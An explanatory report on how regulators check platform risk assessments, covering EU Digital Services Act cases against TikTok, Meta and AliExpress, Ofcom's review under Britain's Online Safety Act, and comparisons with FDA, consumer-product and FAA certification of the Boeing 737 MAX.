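TikTok's spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok could easily settle the dispute over user control by publishing how many weight-loss videos a random sample of users saw in the month after they pressed "not interested" on one.

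For now, TikTok doesn't have to change anything. "Preliminary" means the Commission has set out its case but has not ruled on it. TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators. The Commission may then confirm the breach and impose a fine, or drop some of its objections.

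### Addictive design at TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

The Commission had already made a preliminary finding in February 2026 about how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed keep people watching TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists signs of compulsive use that TikTok had disregarded in its assessment, such as how often people open the app and how much time minors spend on it at night. An EU spokesperson said TikTok was by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

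In July the European Commission made much the same case against Meta. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) faults the company for disregarding what it knew about minors' use at night, and for not considering how its short videos and stories might encourage excessive use. The Commission wants TikTok and Meta to introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt their recommender systems. Meta would also have to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

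The Commission found that teenagers can easily dismiss even the Meta time reminders that are on by default, and that these reminders don't meaningfully reduce use. It judged the tools by their effect, whereas YouTube's auditor had only confirmed that similar tools existed. But the Commission hasn't published the figures behind its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the reminders cut use by 2 percent or not at all.

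None of these findings contradicts the 2024 audits. The auditors of all three services had declined to judge systemic risk because the Commission was already investigating. The Commission then took about two years to publish its first view on addictive design. During that time, the companies published new assessments and paid for new audits, but neither the auditors nor the Commission gave the public an independent verdict on the feeds.

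### From a request for information to a fine

The case against AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, has gone through almost every stage of the procedure. The dates come from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain.

1. The Commission asks the company for information. It sent AliExpress formal requests in November 2023 and January 2024.
2. It opens formal proceedings, as it did in March 2024.
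3. It adopts preliminary findings, and the company can see the file and reply. AliExpress received its findings in June 2025.
4. The company may offer binding commitments, which work like a settlement. The Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress on most of the issues on the same day as it adopted the preliminary findings, but they did not cover risk assessment and mitigation.
5. The Commission adopts a decision. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million.
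6. The company submits a plan to end the breach, in this case by 20 October 2026. The Board has a month to comment on it, and the Commission has another month to decide and set a deadline for carrying it out.
7. The company can appeal to the EU's General Court and then to the Court of Justice.

A company that still doesn't comply faces periodic penalty payments. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum initial fine is 6 percent of turnover, which would be about $11 billion on that figure. AliExpress has received the largest fine so far.

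The stages have taken very different lengths of time:

| Case | Months from opening to preliminary finding | Months from preliminary finding to decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | 7 | 17 | €120 million |
| Temu, assessment of illegal products | 9 | 10 | €200 million |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 15 | 13 | €550 million |
| TikTok, addictive design | 24 | Undecided after 10 | – |
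| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | 26 | Undecided after 5 | – |
| Facebook and Instagram, scam advertisements | 31 | Just begun | – |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 33 | Undecided after 1 | – |

If the Commission takes another 10 to 17 months to decide on rabbit holes, as it did in the three completed cases, its decision will come between September 2027 and April 2028. A child who was 13 when the investigation opened in February 2024 would by then be about 17. If the Commission finds a breach, agreeing on a plan to end it would take roughly five more months, and an appeal could add years.

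### Which breaches have been easiest to prove

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, against X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three transparency breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled people about who was behind an account, kept a poor public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Brussels Signal (2026) reports fines of about €45 million, €35 million and €40 million for these breaches, respectively.

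An investigator can prove breaches like these by buying a checkmark, searching the advertising record or applying for data. The fine did not cover the failings in X's risk assessment that FTI Consulting identified in its 2024 audit.

The fine on Temu, another Chinese marketplace, was for a poor risk assessment, according to EUbusiness. The AliExpress decision covered both the assessment and the safeguards. AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected and removed illegal products, and had not checked whether it had enough staff to review them. The Commission's own tests showed that the company recommended or advertised many illegal products before it effectively removed them. Some stayed on sale for weeks after the company detected them.

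These cases were easier because other laws already specify which toys and cosmetics are illegal. Investigators could find a dangerous toy, report it and see how long the listing stayed up. That test doesn't work for a video about dieting, which is legal and may be harmless to most viewers.

Part of the AliExpress decision could still help the Commission against TikTok. AliExpress relied on a single quantitative indicator that didn't properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing. TikTok's use of video removals to support its rating for rabbit holes has the same flaw. A company can choose an indicator that measures the right thing without knowing exactly how much harm is acceptable.

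AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored the company's "sound risk management framework" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that AliExpress intends to appeal. The Commission had counted the Act's novelty in AliExpress's favour, so later offenders could pay more.

The Commission's actions in late 2026 fit the same pattern. In November it accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Auditors had also found breaches most easily in duties of this kind.

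On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, millions of which had appeared billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. Comparing assessments from year to year takes little work and can catch a company that keeps describing a problem without solving it. An auditor could make the same comparison for compulsive use.

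The Commission has not yet issued a final decision on structural harm caused by a company's feed. Its fines on Temu and AliExpress show that it will punish a careless assessment, but the courts have not yet ruled on how much care the Act requires when the harm is psychological and the content is legal.

### Is the law clear enough?

*Press-Release Governance* (2026), an essay by Julian Morgan on Verfassungsblog, presents the main legal objection to the cases on addictive design. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule that made clear what the company had to do. The Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks to mental wellbeing, but it doesn't mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks after public consultation, but it has issued none on addictive design in general.

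Verfassungsblog's earlier article on TikTok partly answers this by citing the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which recommend turning off autoplay and notifications by default and not exposing minors to endless scrolling. TikTok and Meta therefore knew what the Commission expected for children. But the guidelines interpret a different provision of the Act, only encourage platforms to extend the measures to adults, and appeared more than a year after the Commission opened both cases.

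Morgan's objection is stronger against the remedies than against the criticism of the assessments. A company required to assess how its feed affects children's health could have foreseen that it should examine how much children use the feed at night. It had less reason to expect an order to disable autoplay for everyone. A court could accept that TikTok's assessment was inadequate and still reject some of the design changes.

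The essay argues that the Commission knows its legal position is weak and uses preliminary findings to open negotiations. The companies can avoid years of litigation by offering to redesign their products, and the Commission gets a result without defending its reading of the law in court. A settlement could help users much sooner than litigation would. However, the two sides would negotiate it mostly in private, and Jahangir reports that an earlier settlement, AliExpress's 2025 commitments, lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification.

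A better settlement with TikTok would include a numerical limit. TikTok might promise, for example, that no more than 1 percent of teenagers would see over 20 videos a day on a theme such as weight loss, and let an outside body check this every month on a random sample of accounts. Experts could argue about the threshold, but everyone would know whether TikTok had kept its promise.

Dittmer, who writes about Amnesty's research as a participant, argues that the Act puts regulators at a disadvantage by making them prove a breach without first setting clear standards. She wants binding design standards that would require companies to prove with specific evidence that their products are safe. Shifting the burden of proof to companies can decide a case when the measured effects are small, but EU lawmakers would first have to agree on the standards.

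### The Commission's independence

The Commission has a much stronger public mandate than any reviewer a platform hires. Elected lawmakers passed the Act and gave the Commission the job of enforcing it against the largest platforms. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament votes on whether to approve them.

Its funding also gives platforms little leverage. Peers notes that designated companies must pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. American banks must also pay fees to their supervisors. But the Act caps the Commission's fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit pays nothing, and the fee doesn't rise with the cost of investigating a difficult company.

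The Commission seems to have too few resources for the size of the task. It supervises 28 services, each of which files a new assessment every year, and it had imposed three fines by July 2026. Some of the delay may come from the companies' right to defend themselves and the difficulty of the evidence, so slow enforcement alone doesn't prove a shortage of staff.

The Commission's political leadership raises a different concern. The Commission investigates, prosecutes and decides these cases, and it also proposes new laws. Officials described the rabbit-hole case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a bill the Commission proposed in September 2026 that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. An authority that wants support for a bill has a reason to announce a dramatic finding. But investigators are well placed to notice where the law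 is inadequate, and officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The bill would also set the standard in legislation, where it belongs, though TikTok could argue that the Commission would not need a new law if existing law already prohibited such feeds.

The Board provides some outside scrutiny but can't overrule the Commission. After the Commission fined X, the Board worried that parts of the company's plan for advertising transparency and researchers' access were insufficient. Jahangir reports that the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. Outsiders could more easily judge who was right if the Commission published its reasons whenever it departed from the Board's advice.

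The United States government has put pressure on the EU over the Act. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. Both companies fined over their risk assessments are Chinese, while Meta's cases have ended in commitments or are still undecided. This difference is weak evidence that the pressure has worked, because the difficulty of proving psychological harm explains the delays better than the companies' nationality does. TikTok also has a Chinese parent, and its case on addictive design has moved about as slowly as Meta's. The Commission has also continued to announce findings against Meta, most recently in December 2026.

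Other critics fear for free speech. ADF International, a Christian legal advocacy group, said of X's appeal that the Commission can define the rules on content moderation, investigate, enforce and punish "with no meaningful checks and balances". That overstates the case, because the EU courts can cancel or reduce a fine. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each filed an appeal in February 2026. But the courts may take years, and a smaller company might give in before they rule.

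None of the breaches for which the Commission fined X involved leaving up lawful posts, and in the TikTok case officials stressed that they weren't asking the company to remove anything. But ranking still affects who hears a speaker. A woman recovering from an eating disorder may post videos that help others, and a crude limit on the subject would hide them along with the harmful ones. The Commission's preference for users' explicit choices would reduce this danger, since people who wanted such videos could ask for them. If officials drew up a list of sensitive themes, it would need closer scrutiny.

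So far the courts have mostly ruled on which companies the Act covers. Peers reports that the General Court rejected challenges from Zalando and Amazon in 2025 and from Stripchat in October 2026. Zalando and Amazon have appealed. The rulings support the Commission's authority over large platforms but don't settle what a diligent assessment of mental health risks must contain.

### National regulators and the review of the Act

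The Commission also depends on each country's Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. Ireland's coordinator supported the TikTok investigation, and the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators supplied complaints for the case about scam advertisements. Coordinators can hear from users in their own language and may spot problems that don't show up in a company's EU-wide figures.

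MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) describes a survey of coordinators from 14 of the EU's 27 member states, conducted between 3 June and 15 July 2026, on how national institutions, resources and coordination affect how the Act works in practice. MedDMO calls the survey exploratory, and it is better evidence of the coordinators' experience than of whether users are safer.

On 4 December 2026 the European Commission began collecting evidence for its own evaluation of the Act. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites comments from companies, regulators, researchers and the public until 22 January 2027. The provisions it lists include reporting illegal content, handling complaints and settling disputes out of court. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention risk assessments or audits. The Commission aims to finish by November 2027, so it may finish before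 it decides whether TikTok's feed broke the law.

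## Ofcom's review of risk assessments in Britain

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, companies assess the risks of their own services, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand the assessments and judge them itself. Britain does not require a yearly outside audit, as the EU does. Ofcom also tells companies in advance which risks to look for and which safeguards to adopt. This gives them more certainty than TikTok and Meta had in the EU's cases on addictive design, but a company can follow Ofcom's advice without making children any safer.

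### From a risk rating to a list of measures

Every service covered by the Online Safety Act must assess the risk that its users will come across illegal content, such as posts encouraging suicide. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess their exposure to content that is legal but harmful to them, such as posts promoting eating disorders. The Act sets no minimum number of users, so these duties apply to hobby forums as well as to Instagram. A new service has three months to complete its first assessment, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

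The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", a standard that Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* explains. Ofcom also publishes a Register of Risks, its own account of the causes of illegal online harms and their effects on people. For children's assessments, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children's risk assessment duties* recommends a four-step method in which the company identifies the kinds of harmful content children might see, rates the risk of each, chooses safety measures, and keeps the assessment up to date. The company must also revise the assessment before making a significant change to the service.

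Ofcom's codes of practice recommend safety measures. A company that carries out the measures recommended for a safety duty legally counts as having met that duty. It can choose other measures instead, but Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) explains that these must be capable of meeting the duty, and the company has to record why it thinks they do.

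Suppose a code recommended only a button that lets children ask for fewer posts on a subject. One company adds the button, but hardly anyone presses it, and girls see as many posts about starving themselves as before. A second company changes its ranking formula instead, which halves the number of these posts that girls see. The first company is legally safe because it followed the code, while the second has to defend its choice.

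The codes don't protect a company that assesses its risks carelessly. But the assessment affects how much of a code applies, because many measures are only for services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm. A platform that rates its risk as low has fewer measures to carry out for the same legal protection, so it has a reason to underrate the risk unless Ofcom checks the rating.

Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government drew up its plans for the law, told a House of Lords committee that he had preferred a general duty of care and rejected a list of dos and don'ts because it would go out of date almost immediately. The codes have partly restored such a list. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the duty of care, told the same hearing that the codes concentrate on removing content and checking ages, two things the Act specifically mentions. Both remarks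 come from an uncorrected transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

A code could also recommend that large platforms measure results, for example by asking a random sample of children each month what they had seen and adjusting the feed until the share who had seen self-harm content fell below a set level. Companies would still know what they had to do, but they would lose their legal protection if they added a button and ignored the figures.

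### Ofcom's powers

Ofcom can send a company a legally binding notice demanding its assessment, internal documents or data, and can require managers and other staff to attend interviews. Ofcom ordered 30 companies to submit their second-year assessments for 43 services by 31 July 2026, according to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). It can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to cut off a service.

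Ofcom can also order a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert on the matter. It can appoint the expert itself or have the company appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays either way. A platform therefore has less influence over the expert than the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors, especially if Ofcom makes the appointment.

A skilled person could be very useful for assessing structural harm. For example, an epidemiologist could repeat a platform's analysis of a holdout test or check whether the company had stopped an experiment early because it disliked the results. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) was considering skilled person reports to check what Meta, TikTok and YouTube had told it about their feeds. It was also considering remote inspections, in which officials watch algorithms and moderation systems operate in real time.

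Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) notes that Ofcom had indicated it would save these powers for the most serious cases. That limits their value as a deterrent. If Ofcom picked five of the 43 services at random each year for a skilled person's report, each service would have a 46 percent chance of at least one report within five years, and companies would have to prepare every assessment knowing it might be reviewed.

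Companies pay fees to cover Ofcom's online safety work, and Linklaters puts the cost at about £88 million for 2026–27. Meta, which Linklaters represents in the case, has challenged the rules for calculating these fees and the maximum fines, arguing among other things that Ofcom should count only revenue from British users. If British users brought in 5 percent of a company's revenue, Meta's approach would cut the maximum percentage fine from 10 percent of worldwide revenue to 0.5 percent, though the alternative maximum of £18 million would remain.

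Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that the regulator had two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Ofcom had 450 people working on online safety by then. Its funding doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill, but large companies can still make its decisions expensive to defend.

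### What Ofcom found in the assessments

In 2025 Ofcom read 104 assessments, totalling more than 10,000 pages. Katten's *New year, new risk assessment*, a law firm's summary, counts 72 on illegal content and 32 on children. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) told companies to improve in five areas:

1. cover every kind of illegal and harmful content
2. analyse more carefully how the service's features affect risk
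3. show why they are confident that their safeguards work
4. base their decisions on relevant evidence
5. make someone responsible for managing the risks

*Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the assessments named nobody responsible for ensuring they were sound. It was published by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity named after a girl who died after seeing suicide and self-harm material online. The foundation cites Ofcom's full report, which found that no platform rated itself as high risk for content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Most chose "low" for suicide and self-harm, and one major platform gave itself a low rating for every harm it analysed.

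These ratings are hard to believe. The foundation cites a survey in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds, and almost half of the girls, had seen content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week on six of the largest sites. A rating should reflect how serious a harm is as well as how common, so a platform could argue that most of these posts were mild. It would need evidence for that, and Ofcom found that companies' evidence was often poor.

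Several companies also failed to explain how they reduced the risk of repeatedly recommending harmful content to the same person, which is the most important omission for structural harm.

The trade association techUK reports in *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* that Ofcom wants companies to take a precautionary approach when the evidence is inconclusive. That puts the burden of proof on the company when it rates a risk.

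Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information. The Molly Rose Foundation says Ofcom asked only five to reconsider their risk ratings, and argues that the regulator tacitly accepted the rest. That was a reasonable inference in December 2025, but Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reported that many services had changed their ratings after hearing from the regulator. It also described "unacceptable issues" with many of the original assessments. Ofcom hasn't published the old and new ratings side by side, so outsiders can't tell how much they changed. In April 2026, Ofcom expected that some of the most widely used services would have to publish summaries of their assessments later that year.

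### A missing assessment and a poor one

Ofcom asked the American message board 4chan for its risk assessment in 2025 but got no answer, so it never had an assessment to review. According to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court that August, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000 for not responding, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.

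Ofcom then examined whether 4chan had done a risk assessment at all, as its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* sets out. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000. Most of this was for having no effective age checks, and £50,000 was for not doing a risk assessment, with a further £200 a day if 4chan still hadn't done one by 2 April, according to Engadget's *UK fines 4chan nearly $700,000 for failing its online safety act obligations*.

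It is easier to prove that a company has no written assessment than to show that a long, well-presented one is wrong. Ofcom faced the harder task with Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and handled it by negotiation. After Ofcom's enforcement team intervened, Snap significantly changed several of its risk ratings. Ofcom says the revised assessment of illegal content will require Snapchat to adopt a broad range of safety measures.

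The platform that had rated every risk as low was probably Snapchat, because the foundation says Ofcom was still negotiating with that platform in December 2025, and Ofcom later named Snap as having gone through this process. If so, Snap changed its ratings without paying a fine. This is good evidence that a regulator can improve an assessment by reading it closely. But the case also suggests that a company has little to lose by understating its risks at first, since it will probably face nothing worse than having to correct the ratings later.

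### Whether children see less harm

Ofcom surveyed children before and after the duties to protect them took effect on 25 July 2025. In November and December 2025, 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had come across harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same share as in the spring. The share who had seen bullying content rose from 58 to 62 percent. About a third of those who described a particular incident said it happened while they were scrolling through their feed, the most common answer.

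Wright argued that a lack of change doesn't necessarily mean the Act is failing, because new harms keep appearing. He may be right, since without a comparison group nobody can tell how much harmful content British children would have seen if the Act had not passed. The second survey also took place only four months after the duties began.

The measure could hide a large improvement. Suppose a child sees an average of ten harmful posts every four weeks and platforms cut that to two. If the posts appear at random, the chance of seeing at least one in four weeks falls only from almost 100 percent to 86 percent (1 − e⁻²). To track structural harm, Ofcom should also ask how often children see such posts, or check a random sample of feeds with the families' permission.

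In March 2026 Ofcom asked the largest platforms to make children's feeds safer. TikTok and YouTube made no significant new commitments and said their feeds were already safe. Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok in July, partly because its software may have failed to identify many children by their behaviour. If TikTok has followed the relevant codes, it will have a strong defence even if children still see too much harmful content.

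### How much slow harm the Act reaches

The Act's duties to children are mainly about content, but assessments must also consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay. The Act also counts harm that comes from seeing the same kind of content repeatedly, so it clearly covers a feed that shows a girl 200 posts promoting starvation, even if no single post would have hurt her.

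A feed of cheerful clips about slimmer, richer and more popular girls is much harder for Ofcom to regulate, because none of the clips promotes an eating disorder or contains bullying. Ofcom could try to use the Act's broader category, which covers other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. But if the feed lowers the average girl's mood by 0.05 standard deviations, a company could argue that the harm isn't significant. Ofcom would need to find a subgroup that suffered much more, and the Act doesn't oblige companies to run the experiments that would reveal one. The EU's law covers risks from a service's design more directly, so the European Commission could challenge TikTok over videos that broke no rules.

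Ofcom must report on content harmful to children at least every three years, and published its first report, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October. Linklaters had expected it to advise on whether to change the Act's categories of harmful content. Widening them might bring in some of the cheerful clips, but it could also lead platforms to hide thousands of harmless ones when the problem is how the feed combines them.

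Many AI chatbots fall outside the Act. According to Linklaters, a chatbot is exempt if people interact only with the bot and it does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. A company could therefore make such a chatbot more emotionally addictive without having to assess the change under the Act. A law passed in April 2026 lets the government bring these chatbots under the Act, and Linklaters expected the government to do so by the end of the year.

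The government also announced in June 2026 that it would ban under-16s from social media, probably from spring 2027. A ban could reduce slow harm without anyone having to prove how the feed causes it, but only if age checks work. Ofcom found that 84 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds had used at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13, though some may have used YouTube through a permitted supervised account. A ban wouldn't protect anyone 16 or over, so someone would still have to assess the feeds they use.

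### Too cautious or too intrusive

The Molly Rose Foundation objects that Ofcom relied mostly on private discussions even though it still had concerns about several companies' assessments. It also criticises Ofcom for accepting in principle that Meta could use generative AI to write its assessments. Wright told the Lords that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take".

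Cheshire answers that Ofcom first had to spend a year and a half writing codes, because it can't measure a company's response or enforce the rules without them. That better explains a delay in enforcing the safety duties than leniency about assessments, since Ofcom already had guidance on how to do those. But private pressure did get a response from all 11 platforms, probably sooner than contested fines would have. Ofcom could keep that advantage and still deter other companies by publishing each company's original and revised ratings. In December 2025, it promised enforcement action if the next year's assessments didn't improve enough.

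The foundation also complained that Ofcom didn't plan further measures to strengthen its codes until at least late 2027. Ofcom did announce stronger rules in November 2026, but *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) concerns an acute harm that is already illegal. As with the EU's first cases, this was easier to address than the gradual effects of a feed.

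Others think Ofcom already asks for too much. In spring 2026 it persuaded five of the six services most popular with children to notify it whenever they updated their assessments for a significant change. Ofcom itself said this went beyond the companies' legal duties, and the law firm Slaughter and May says in *Protecting children online* that the regulator is adding unnecessary requirements to the law. The companies agreed, but it is hard to refuse a regulator that can fine you 10 percent of your revenue. If Ofcom needs advance notice, Parliament should require it openly.

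The concern about speech is more serious where the law might require platforms to search for illegal posts. Damian Collins, a former MP who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, told the Lords that Parliament intended companies to look for these posts before anyone complained. He said that Ofcom reads the Act differently, and that Canada's new law expressly rules out a duty to scan.

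Wider scanning could lead platforms to remove many lawful posts. Suppose one post in a thousand is illegal, and software catches 95 percent of illegal posts but wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of a million posts, it would catch 950 illegal ones and flag 9,990 lawful ones. If the platform deleted everything the software flagged, it would remove more than ten lawful posts for every illegal one. Human reviewers could prevent most of these mistakes, but many companies would find it cheaper to delete too much. Scanning is easier to justify for known images of child abuse, which software can match with few mistakes, than for arguments whose legality depends on context.

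Small services complain that even a harmless forum must spend time on an assessment. The law firm Wiggin points out that Ofcom's 2025 findings mostly came from the largest or riskiest services, and hopes Ofcom will expect less of small ones. Ofcom should expect less of them, at least for structural harm. A forum with 300 members could never detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations in their mood, so asking it to try would create paperwork without producing evidence. It can still check whether strangers are sending private messages to children, which a careful moderator can do without a large experiment.

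## Product-safety agencies: drugs, consumer goods and aircraft

In Britain, a platform can launch a new feed after assessing the risks itself, and Ofcom might not read the assessment. A drug company can't sell a new pill this way, but a manufacturer can sell a new toaster without showing the government any assessment. Calls to regulate platforms "like products" can therefore mean different things. In the United States, drugs, consumer goods and aircraft have separate agencies with different rules about who has to prove what, and when.

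### Drugs: proof before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company runs and pays for the trials. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan and the results of laboratory and animal tests, and the FDA can stop the trial. The company usually tests the drug on small groups first, then runs large trials in which it randomly assigns some people to the drug and others to a placebo or an existing treatment. It has to show that the drug is safe and that it works, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

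A drug company produces nearly all the data the FDA reviews, so it has much the same conflict of interest as a platform that studies its own feed. But the FDA sees the trial plan in advance and can reanalyse the results patient by patient. A drug company would also have trouble hiding a disappointing trial that it abandoned, whereas the public learned about Facebook's Project Mercury only from a lawsuit. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, but they owe those fees regardless of what the FDA decides.

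Congress gave the FDA these powers in stages, mostly after disasters, as Tutt (2017) recounts in *An FDA for Algorithms*. A 1906 law set rules on purity and labelling. In 1937 a Tennessee company mixed an antibacterial drug with a sweet-tasting liquid so that children would take it. The company didn't test the mixture for toxicity, and the liquid was a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, most of them children. The next year, Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before selling them.

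The 1938 law didn't specify what tests a company had to do, and it let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that it also promoted for nausea in pregnancy. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims didn't match the results of even basic animal tests. During that year, it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with disabilities, including a few in the United States, where the company had already handed out tens of thousands of doses as an "experiment". Congress then required controlled trials and explicit approval.

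Even good trials miss rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them develops a certain illness, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people take the drug, as many as 10,000 could fall ill. Companies therefore have to report side effects after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can demand new warnings or further studies, or withdraw its approval.

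Reports of side effects work best when the harm is unusual, as thalidomide's birth defects were, and work badly when it is already common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after launch, because a trial against a placebo showed it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so no doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused. Depression among teenagers presents the same difficulty, and a regulator that relied on reports from parents and doctors could wait years to learn whether a platform was contributing to it.

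### Consumer goods: sale first, recall later

Most household goods need no approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets standards for some of them, and a laboratory it accepts has to test children's products, but otherwise a company can start selling when it considers its product safe. If the company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission within 24 hours. The two then usually negotiate a recall, and the company offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. If the company refuses, the commission has to prove its case at a hearing before it can order a recall, and people can go on using the product in the meantime.

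This system depends on somebody noticing the defect. If a small part comes off a toy and a child chokes on it, the parents know what happened and which toy caused it. When a feed harms a child slowly, parents have no comparable event to report, so platforms would have to report experimental results instead.

That duty is of little use if a company can stop testing. A sensible system for platforms would therefore require testing, as drug law does, but let companies launch without prior approval, as makers of consumer goods can.

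Recalls would work better for feeds than for toys. The owners of a dangerous toy may never hear about the recall, but a platform can return every user to the previous version of its software within days. That weakens the case for requiring approval before launch, at least when the harm is slow and people recover from it. A rollback would do little for a teenager who developed an eating disorder while the new version was being tested.

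### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Like drug companies, aircraft manufacturers need approval before they sell a new product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. But the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives" and controlled their careers, while their job was to represent the FAA.

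The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) reconstructs how the danger of MCAS went unaddressed, from an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots react within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

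In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Boeing didn't redo its failure analysis for the more powerful version. Michael Teal, the chief engineer who approved the redesign, later told investigators he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also hadn't known about the simulator result.

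Some of the people who worked for the FAA inside Boeing saw the problem. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised another concern, about faulty readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted it and the FAA didn't hear of it. Four representatives knew about the ten-second reaction in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

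The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 led the MCAS flight-control software to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

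Boeing and the FAA weren't solely to blame. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the system that moved the tail. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention cutting the power. That information might have saved the next crew. But the pilots had to diagnose the problem without knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had kept it from them.

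### What the inquiries concluded

The House committee blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA for delegating too much and becoming captured. Democratic staff wrote the report, which may have biased it towards regulation, but nonpartisan inquiries found many of the same faults. The FAA commissioned one of these, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which drew on specialists from NASA and other aviation authorities. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel found that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. Insurance Journal reports that the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees with authority to approve design changes.

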